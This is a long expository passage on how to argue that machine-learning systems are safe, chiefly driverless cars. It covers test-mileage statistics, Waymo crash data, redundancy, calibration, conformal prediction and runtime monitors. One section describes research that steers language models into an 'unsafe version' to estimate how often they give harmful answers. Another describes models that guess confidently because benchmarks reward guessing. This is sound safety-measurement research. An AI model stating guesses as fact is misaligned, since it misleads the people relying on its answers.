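Safety engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, applied the same calculation to aircraft software. Showing that software meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than 300 years. They concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

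Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian reasoning. If all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about even. A year without failure therefore supports a modest prediction about the next year and almost none about the next thousand years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet has to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. Reported injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show the same for injuries.

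Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years to cover that distance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message sent to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, accepts this calculation but challenges the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. A larger fleet does shorten the test, but the measurement still requires about 96 deaths.

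Estimates of the necessary mileage also depend on the statistical method. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates: 5 billion miles from RAND to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, 5 billion from Volvo to show 50%, and 30 billion from the technology company Mobileye to show 99.9%. The paper objects that all three use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no crashes, for example, the simplest Gaussian interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the fleet will never crash. The paper proposes an alternative that sets limits for zero to ten fatal crashes.

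### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to provide direct evidence about common harms. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. On its data hub, Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million miles across five areas by the end of June 2026, and compares the crashes on those miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas.

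The table gives the number of crashes that Waymo's figures imply, and the highest crash rate compatible with that number at 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 0.048 | 0.34 |
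| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

Even the upper limits are far below the benchmarks, so chance cannot explain the difference for any of these outcomes. The last row is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it cannot obtain the police report. But if the true number were six, the upper limit would still be about a fifth of the benchmark.

Results for single cities are less secure. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, about ten such crashes would be expected at the human benchmark rate, so having none is strong evidence of a lower rate. In Atlanta, only about two would be expected over Waymo's 8.6 million miles. The upper limit on Waymo's crash rate there is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

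Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still too few to show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Its comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the upper limit would be about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. With one fatal crash, it would take about 435 million miles to show that the rate is no higher than that average. The national average is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes motorways and rural roads, and Waymo advises against using it for city driving.

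The mileage is also much better evidence for a comparison with average human drivers than with good ones. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says it cannot easily remove them because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The new United Nations rules, however, require a comparison with a competent human driver. Crash counts also omit dangerous behaviour, such as driving past a school bus, when it does not cause a crash.

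Waymo made these comparisons itself, but its crash data come from mandatory reports to the US regulator, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to, as IIHS notes, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for their cars.

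### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule applies to independent trials, and recorded data often contain fewer of these than they appear to. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all 3,000 frames of a test set. If the frames were independent, this result would support a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1%. But if the frames show 100 people for 30 frames each, and the detector tends to find or miss a given person in all 30, the test is closer to 100 trials, which would only support a claim that the miss rate is below 3%.

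The trials must also match the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in service, or Burton's P(i) taken over all inputs. Suppose a car meets 85% of its pedestrians in daylight and 15% at dusk, and the detector passes 3,000 independent trials, all in daylight. Its daylight failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, but the trials don't limit its failure rate at dusk. If engineers assume that it always fails at dusk, the upper limit on its overall failure rate is 0.85 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 100%, or about 15%, and another million daylight trials would barely lower it.

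A test that represents current use may not represent later use, because the inputs can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can arise within one city, as when electric scooters become common, or when a fleet expands into places with different road users or weather. The same software can then fail much more often, as the detector that misses people pushing bicycles would in a university town. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million miles can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate in a snowstorm.

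The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A fleet's total mileage combines many software versions, and the newest has driven only a small part of it. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and updates its software monthly can show, at best, that each version causes fewer than 0.3 serious crashes per million miles. That limit is higher than the human benchmark of 0.21. Miles driven by older versions are still relevant if the versions are similar, but someone has to argue that they are.

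One way to do so is to bound the new failures separately:

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + P(old version right, new version wrong)

Engineers can estimate the last term by running both versions on recorded drives and investigating every input on which they disagree. Replaying 30 million independent inputs without a new failure would put an upper bound of about 10⁻⁷ on it. This is much cheaper than driving the distance again, but the recordings show only what happened when the old version was driving. If the new version would have braked earlier or changed lanes, other road users would have reacted differently, and the recordings don't show how. Waymo's August 2025 update changed how cars behaved while waiting for a school bus, and replaying separate frames can miss that kind of change.

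Finally, the tester has to recognise a failure by comparing the detector's output with the labels, which can contain the same mistakes. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the data set cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 without further checks.

### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have reviewed the design, tested its parts and perhaps operated an earlier version. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the test results. However, it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one in detail.

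Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. Suppose they are willing to state only that, before the test, they are 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. This worst case puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the limit p, where a bad system is most likely to pass unnoticed. For a prior confidence θ, the confidence after n failure-free trials is at least

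θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose ε is a tenth of the target rate of one collision per 3.85 million km. With 90% prior confidence that the true rate is at most ε, about 3.2 million km without a collision give 95% confidence in the target, compared with 11.6 million km under the 3/p rule. With 80% prior confidence the distance is about 6.7 million km, and with 50% it is about 12.6 million km, which is more than the 3/p rule requires.

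The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, which the calculation cannot check, so an overconfident team will need fewer kilometres than a careful one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) mention earlier work in which some of them combined prior knowledge with driving data to improve on Kalra and Paddock's approach. They acknowledge that that work did not discuss where to obtain the prior knowledge.

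### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes will happen from data on near misses. The theory describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, and engineers have long used it to estimate floods higher than any on record. For cars, researchers can record the time to collision, which falls to zero in a crash. It is the number of seconds left before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course.

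Call an encounter a near miss if the time falls below one second. Under fairly general conditions, the amount by which it falls below a sufficiently low threshold follows approximately a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a near miss becomes a crash is then

(1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ, measured in seconds, sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the extremes die away. Suppose the near misses give σ = 0.1. If ξ is close to 0, about one near miss in 22,000 becomes a crash. If ξ is 0.1, it is about one in 1,000. If ξ is −0.1, the model implies that a crash can never happen.

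An estimate of ξ from 100 near misses has a typical error of about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these three cases. The method also assumes that crashes are extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that always brakes but sometimes brakes late. It is much less plausible when the car does not detect the pedestrian at all, because near misses with pedestrians it did detect do not show how often this happens.

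### Weighting robustness by use

Dong and colleagues get more information from each labelled example. Their model divides the possible inputs into small regions. For each region, it estimates how often inputs from there will occur in use and what share of them the classifier gets wrong. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum:

P(misclassification) = sum over regions of [P(region in use) × share of region misclassified]

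Suppose the classifier gets one input in 100,000 wrong in a region that accounts for 70% of use, one in 10,000 in a region that accounts for 25%, and one in 100 in a region that accounts for the remaining 5%. The overall error rate is about 0.053%, and the rarest region contributes 94% of it. Engineers can see from this where more data or a better model would help most.

Testing this way requires fewer labels because a tester can alter one labelled image thousands of times by tiny amounts, assume the correct label stays the same, and count the wrong answers. Many robustness methods check only whether any small change causes a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the proportion of changes that do, which is more useful for a safety case because every practical model gets some altered inputs wrong. They tried their approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

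The assumption about labels is safe only for very small changes. Testers cannot turn an image of a standing adult into one of a person in a wheelchair through a series of tiny pixel changes that they would regard as harmless, so robustness around the first image is little evidence of robustness around the second. The method also needs a good estimate of the operational profile, which is hard to get for images because they have so many dimensions that any data set leaves most regions empty.

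### Redundancy

A manufacturer can also design the car so that it needs less evidence about each part. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the paper's example, a car with camera, lidar and radar channels brakes when at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so an error in one channel cannot by itself cause a needless stop or prevent a necessary one.

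In the example, engineers record 1,000 representative encounters, in which the channels miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), the average under a prior that treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

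p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops. The design therefore appears to reduce the data a hundredfold. (The figure is an average estimate, not a 95% limit, and Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in the numbers.)

Nearly all of the reduction in testing depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. If thick spray blinds both together in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. The 1,000 recorded encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them includes such spray. To show by testing alone that common causes add no more than 10⁻⁵, engineers would need about 300,000 encounters, and the redundant design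 was meant to avoid testing on that scale. Butler and Finelli made essentially this objection to redundant software in 1993.

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers made similar mistakes.

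Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step. They support this assumption by using different kinds of sensor and training each channel on separate data. Where engineers can identify a common cause, they split the data by condition and estimate the failure rates for each. For instance, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so treating these effects as independent would underestimate the risk. This method covers only the causes that engineers have identified, and Werling and colleagues concede that any remaining dependence is hard to estimate from such rare failures.

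Redundancy still helps in the example, because the system fails less often than the estimate for any single channel even when spray blinds two channels at once in one encounter in 10,000. The common cause mainly weakens the claim about how much safer redundancy makes the system.

### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers who study language models face a similar shortage of failures, but unlike road testers, they can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects the count mathematically. The tester draws samples from an altered distribution q instead of the true distribution p, and gives each sample x the weight p(x)/q(x). A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under q as under p then counts as a thousandth of a failure.

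*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful answers. For a given prompt, the researchers adjust the model's internal activity to create a version that resembles the original but gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from that version and reweight the results to estimate how likely the original is to give a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

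The unsafe version has to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original might give. If the original occasionally gives a kind that the unsafe version almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the 500 samples may contain no sign of the error.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular token, even when this happens too rarely to observe by ordinary sampling. They compared importance sampling over inputs with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. On small models, importance sampling gave smaller errors on average across eight kinds of input text.

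*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work with a search through the model's internal activity that moves step by step towards the rare event. In the task it studies, each input has a deterministic output, so chance enters only through the choice of input, much as it does for a repeatable pedestrian detector on a random street. The paper distinguishes this task from estimating the probability of harmful answers to a fixed prompt. It also distinguishes finding one failure from estimating how probable failures are.

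Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), used extreme value theory to predict rare failures from a modest test set. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest one likely to appear among up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The forecast assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not be true when people deliberately search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer.

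Methods that alter a model's internal activity also require access to that activity, which a company lacks if it rents the model through a supplier's server. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses such models. For a car, the input distribution is the harder problem. Wu and Hilton could specify their input distribution exactly, but engineers have to estimate a street's operational profile from recordings. Any error in that profile carries over into the estimated failure rate, however efficient the sampling is.

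## A model's own uncertainty estimates and what the system does with them

A failure rate from testing is an average over many inputs, but a car has to act on the current frame. If the detector's output indicated how likely it was to be wrong about that frame, engineers could make the car slow down or rely more on another sensor when an error is likely. The detector's scores are the obvious estimate to use, but training does not ensure that they match the chance of being right.

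### Measuring calibration

If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it scores 0.9 are correct. Engineers check this by sorting the answers into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with its share of correct answers. The table shows invented results for 1,000 objects that a detector marked as pedestrians.

| Average score in bin | Objects | Actually pedestrians | Share | Gap |
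|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 86% | 9 points |

This detector is overconfident in every bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average score|

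The expected calibration error for the table is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 9, or 9 percentage points. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also defines the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 10 points here.

Scores can have a low ECE and still be of little use. In the earlier invented set of 10,000 image patches, 616 showed a pedestrian. A detector that gave every patch a score of 0.0616 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not distinguish patches with pedestrians from patches without them. For this reason, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between scores and outcomes, which is worse when scores are uninformative as well as when they are miscalibrated.

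ECE can also fail to reveal the errors that matter most for braking. In the same set, 8,000 patches scored 0.002, so with perfect calibration 16 of them would show a pedestrian. If the true number were 32, the gap in that bin would be only 0.2 percentage points and the ECE would hardly change, but a car with a braking threshold of 0.01 would miss twice as many people. Engineers therefore need to check calibration separately at scores too low to trigger braking, which takes a lot of data because so few of those patches contain anyone.

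### Overconfident networks

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence scores were much too high. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the old one.

The likely cause is the loss function. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores closer to 1. In one training run, the share of test images the network labelled wrongly fell from 29% to 27%, but its probability estimates for those images got worse, as measured by a likelihood-based loss.

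Guo and colleagues found a simple remedy, temperature scaling. It uses the same temperature formula as random sampling from a language model, but engineers choose the temperature that makes the labels of some held-out examples most probable. Adjusting this one number reduced the modern network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted accidental details of the held-out examples.

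Temperature scaling never changes which label has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same, but it can change whether a car brakes. A detector that scores each label separately gives a patch with a logit of −4.6 a score of about 0.01. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 raises the score to about 0.09. A car that brakes when a score reaches 0.01 will brake for many more patches after scaling, so engineers have to repeat any tests they ran before it.

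The correction also depends on how closely the held-out examples resemble those the system receives in use. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to the test images of two standard data sets. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger. With temperature scaling, the ECE was low on slightly distorted images but considerably higher on strongly distorted ones. A detector calibrated on clear days may therefore be badly overconfident in fog, when good uncertainty estimates would be most useful.

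These results come from older networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer image models, especially those that do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration degraded less under distribution shift. Engineers can therefore no longer safely assume that a larger or more accurate network is more overconfident, and have to measure calibration for their own model and conditions.

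A well-calibrated model can still make confident mistakes on a particular kind of input, because calibration is an average over all inputs with similar scores. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such mistakes. The researchers first applied temperature scaling to every classifier so that the confident errors they found would be systematic and not just a result of inflated scores.

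### Language models that guess

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently and specifically as a fact. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a state-of-the-art open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

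Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing. If 20% appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone, the initial training on a large body of text.

Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general limit, which applies even if the training data contain no errors:

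error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If the misclassification rate is 10%, |E| is 364 times |V|, and δ is 0.01, the model must produce errors at least about 19% of the time. A smaller δ raises this minimum. A model that always replied "I don't know" would fall below this minimum, but its δ would be large because its outputs would no longer resemble the text it learned from. Good calibration after pretraining is therefore not evidence that a model avoids falsehoods.

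The word "hallucination" has more than one definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines facts by the documents a model learns from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors. This is closer to what a safety case needs, although somebody still has to decide which statements are valid.

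Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when t = 0.9. A guess with probability p of being right then gains points on average only if p is greater than t.

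OpenAI's announcement of the paper illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. The older model answered nearly all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts the older model slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Other measurements also suggest that calibration depends on the stage of training and the questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an ECE of 0.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback, and 7.4% after it. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, came out in January 2025, the first models tested got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 70%. The set exaggerates overconfidence because its makers chose questions that models had got wrong. Still, a calibration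 result for one version of a model on one set of questions is poor evidence about another version or task.

### Randomness in the world and lack of knowledge

Two image patches can both score 0.5 for different reasons. One shows a grey shape at dusk that is too blurred for anyone to identify. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the world or the measurement. More training images of the same quality will not reduce it, though a better sensor might. The other patch is a sharp image of a person on a hoverboard, but the training data contained no hoverboards. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and training on examples of hoverboards would reduce it.

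Engineers can estimate the difference with an ensemble, which is several networks that they train separately, usually on the same data from different random starting values. If p is each network's score and p̄ is the average, the total variance splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between networks

If five networks all score the grey shape 0.5, the total is 0.25 and all of it is in the first part, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. If they score the hoverboard 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but about half of the total comes from disagreement between the networks, which estimates epistemic uncertainty.

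Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, processes the frame, and repeats this with other selections. Engineers train only one network, but the car must run it several times per frame. The output also becomes non-deterministic unless the engineers fix the random seed.

Ensembles did best overall in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on distorted images. The ensembles had ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such gain, so an ensemble's extra capacity does not explain its advantage.

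Agreement between networks is still weak evidence that they are right. Five networks trained on the same mistaken labels will all repeat the mistake. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on images of letters, for which no available answer was right. Most methods still gave a high score to some digit.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike the training data. The simplest method flags an input if the model gives no class a high score. SMIRK's safety cage instead flags objects that a second network reconstructs badly. Other methods measure how far the model's internal activity on an input is from its activity on training examples. How well detection works depends on the data. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates do not reliably detect out-of-distribution cases in tables of medical data.

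### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and his colleagues developed the uncertainty wrapper, software that estimates a model's uncertainty from outside the model. It uses readings of conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens to assign each input to a group. Engineers build the groups with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that separates conditions in which the model often fails from those in which it rarely does. They then use fresh test data to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in each group.

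In an invented example, a detector misses nobody in 3,000 independent encounters in dry daylight, so the limit for that group is 0.1% at 95% confidence. It misses three people in 300 encounters in rain at dusk, which gives a limit of about 2.6%. When the car drives in rain at dusk, the wrapper attaches 2.6% to the detector's output. Another part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the car is outside the intended conditions. If this chance is 0.5%, the worst-case formula from the stop-sign example raises the figure to about 3.1%.

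A reviewer can trace this number back to counts of encounters, which is hardly possible for a raw score. However, every frame in a group gets the same number, whether the pedestrian is in plain view or half hidden. Finer groups would help, but each needs its own test data. The groups also cover only conditions that someone thought of and that the car can measure.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one at a guaranteed average rate. It works with any model, however badly calibrated. For an error target of 1%, the steps might be:

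1. Set aside 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score, which is high when the model fits it badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's score for the correct label.
3. Sort these numbers and take the 990th smallest, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than that value.

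If the 990th value is 0.93, the set contains every label that the model scores at 0.07 or more. An image with scores of 0.67 for "pedestrian", 0.24 for "cyclist" and 0.09 for "background" gets all three labels. An image with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets only "pedestrian". A car programmed to be cautious could brake whenever the set includes "pedestrian".

The proof ranks the new example and the 999 others together by nonconformity. If every order is equally likely, the new example is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The set can exclude the correct label only if the new example is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The guarantee still holds if the model is poor, but the sets are larger and so less useful.

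Exchangeability means that every order of the examples is equally likely. It fails if the calibration examples come from summer and the new ones from winter. It also fails if the 999 calibration examples are frames of 33 people and the next frame shows somebody new.

The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any particular set of 999 examples, the true error rate on new images is fixed, and it can be higher or lower than 1%. For about 95% of such sets, it lies between roughly 0.5% and 1.7%. With a target of one error in 10,000, the required rank exceeds the number of examples unless there are at least 9,999 of them, so the method still needs large calibration sets when the target error rate is small.

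The guarantee's biggest limitation for a safety case is that it covers only the average error rate, not the rate for each condition or person. Suppose 95% of images come from daylight, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% from dusk, with an error rate of 10.5%. The average is 1%, so a guarantee of at most 1% error holds even though the car is dangerous at dusk. Engineers can calibrate separately for conditions such as daylight and dusk, but only if they have named the conditions in advance and have enough examples of each.

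Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that a better method cannot remove this limitation. Mathematicians already knew that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee the target for every exact input under every data distribution and still give informative answers. An exact input almost never recurs, so the data cannot rule out that the model behaves differently there. Foygel Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, an error rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up at least 5% of inputs. A simple but wasteful way to meet it is to reduce the overall error rate to 0.05%. Even if all the errors fell in one group containing 5% of inputs, that group's error rate would be 0.05% / 5%, or 1%. They proved that, without further assumptions about the data, essentially no method can do better. A claim of safety for every kind of road user therefore has to rest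 on assumptions about the data or on evidence about named groups.

### Acting on a doubtful output

An uncertainty estimate makes a car safer only if other software uses it well. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) ask how certain a car should be that it has not missed or misclassified a vehicle before starting an emergency stop. They suggest that the car's internal map should include confidence levels for the position and motion of every relevant object, and perhaps for its identification. The planning software could then leave more room around an object whose position is known only to within a metre.

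If uncertainty is high, the system can abstain from answering. This is often sensible in a hospital, because a model can leave difficult scans to a doctor. If the detector in a moving car abstains, the car still either brakes or drives on, so engineers have to decide in advance what an abstention should trigger. SMIRK does not brake for an object that its safety cage rejects as unfamiliar, on the grounds that a human driver is watching. In a driverless car, the same rejection would usually be a reason to slow down.

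Slowing down gives the car more time and lets it collect more frames. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 49 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but only 28 metres from 14 m/s. If rain reduces the distance at which the detector is reliable to 30 metres, the lower speed is still defensible. Slowing down works well when uncertainty builds gradually, as in worsening rain. It helps much less when a person steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead.

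Handing over to a human takes longer than people tend to expect. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to take control, a car at 60 km/h travels about 167 metres in that time. Rueß and Burton note that emergency braking has to work without human help because people cannot react in time. The human can also be wrong. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals.

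Control can also pass to a simpler controller that engineers have checked by conventional means. A learned planner might drive normally while a short program that can only brake in the current lane stands by. This arrangement, the Simplex architecture, works only if the switch comes early enough. Rueß and Burton express the requirement for emergency braking, EB, as

EB(S) ⊆ S

S is the safety envelope, a set of situations known to be safe enough for the manoeuvre. The formula requires that braking from any situation in S leads to another situation in S. Engineers may be able to prove this mathematically for the braking program, but they also need to know whether the car is in S at a given moment, which depends on where the other road users are.

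A monitor that triggers any of these responses has its own error rates. Suppose a detector fails in one encounter in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those failures but also flags 1% of ordinary encounters. In a million encounters, it catches 90 failures, misses ten and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The monitor is worthwhile if the car only slows a little at each alarm, but not if every alarm causes an emergency stop on a motorway.

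Engineers also need evidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of failures. To show this with 95% confidence, they need it to catch 29 failures in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At one failure per 10,000 encounters, collecting 29 failures takes about 290,000 encounters, almost as many as the 300,000 failure-free encounters that would show directly that the whole system fails less than once in 100,000. Staged or synthetic failures are easier to collect, but the result then applies only to the kinds of failure that the engineers knew how to stage.

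### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that safety arguments should rely as little as possible on a model's own uncertainty estimates. They hold that engineers must understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want the argument to rest on the architecture, with several layers of simpler systems guarding the learned component. Some of these guards should be conventional software that engineers can assure to a high standard.

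Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthy" one that tries to assure the learned part itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention is moving in the wrong direction, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

The approach works best when a guard can do its job without interpreting the surroundings. If a trained model recommended doses for an infusion pump, a few lines of ordinary code could refuse any rate above the maximum for the drug. Reviewers could check those lines completely, and the claim that the pump never exceeds the maximum would not depend on the model's calibration at all. (A dose below the maximum could still be wrong for the patient.)

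A guard against hitting pedestrians is harder to build because it needs their positions. If it takes them from the learned detector, it will let the car drive on whenever the detector misses someone. If it has its own camera and trained model, the safety case has to include an argument for a second learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the same difficulty in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They write that a car needs an accurate model of its world, but that learned perception builds this model and, from the dependability perspective, nobody can assure its accuracy.

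Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection. They describe a spectrum between the two perspectives and say that cars and many other systems need both. For guards that rely on learned perception, they look for ways to reduce the trust placed in it, such as diverse components and "micro-ODDs", small subdivisions of the operational design domain that engineers can treat separately.

A guard can also perform a simpler task than the detector, such as checking whether lidar shows anything solid in the way. Burton and Herd mention plausibility checks based on how far a detected object could move between frames. At 10 frames per second, someone running at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between frames, so if a person disappears from the middle of a clear view, the software can keep them on its map and treat the disappearance as a likely error. This catches brief misses, but not a person whom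 the detector never reported.

The architecture thus reduces, but does not eliminate, what a reviewer has to believe about the learned detector. Burton and Herd reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They expect that in most realistic applications engineers will be unable to reduce the model's weaknesses to an acceptable level, so the safety case needs a claim that monitors and fallbacks handle the remaining weaknesses, and evidence of how many errors they catch.

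### When nobody can define the distribution

Out-of-distribution detection seems to offer an attractive argument for a safety case. The argument is that tests show the model is reliable on familiar inputs and a monitor flags unfamiliar ones, so every input is either safe to process or flagged.

The argument depends on a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Burton and Herd analyse this argument for a pedestrian detector and trace the difficulty to an earlier claim in the safety case, that engineers have defined the input space well enough. They usually have not, since otherwise they would know which people were missing from the training data and could add them. The monitor is meant to compensate for gaps in the definition, but engineers need that definition to show that the monitor works.

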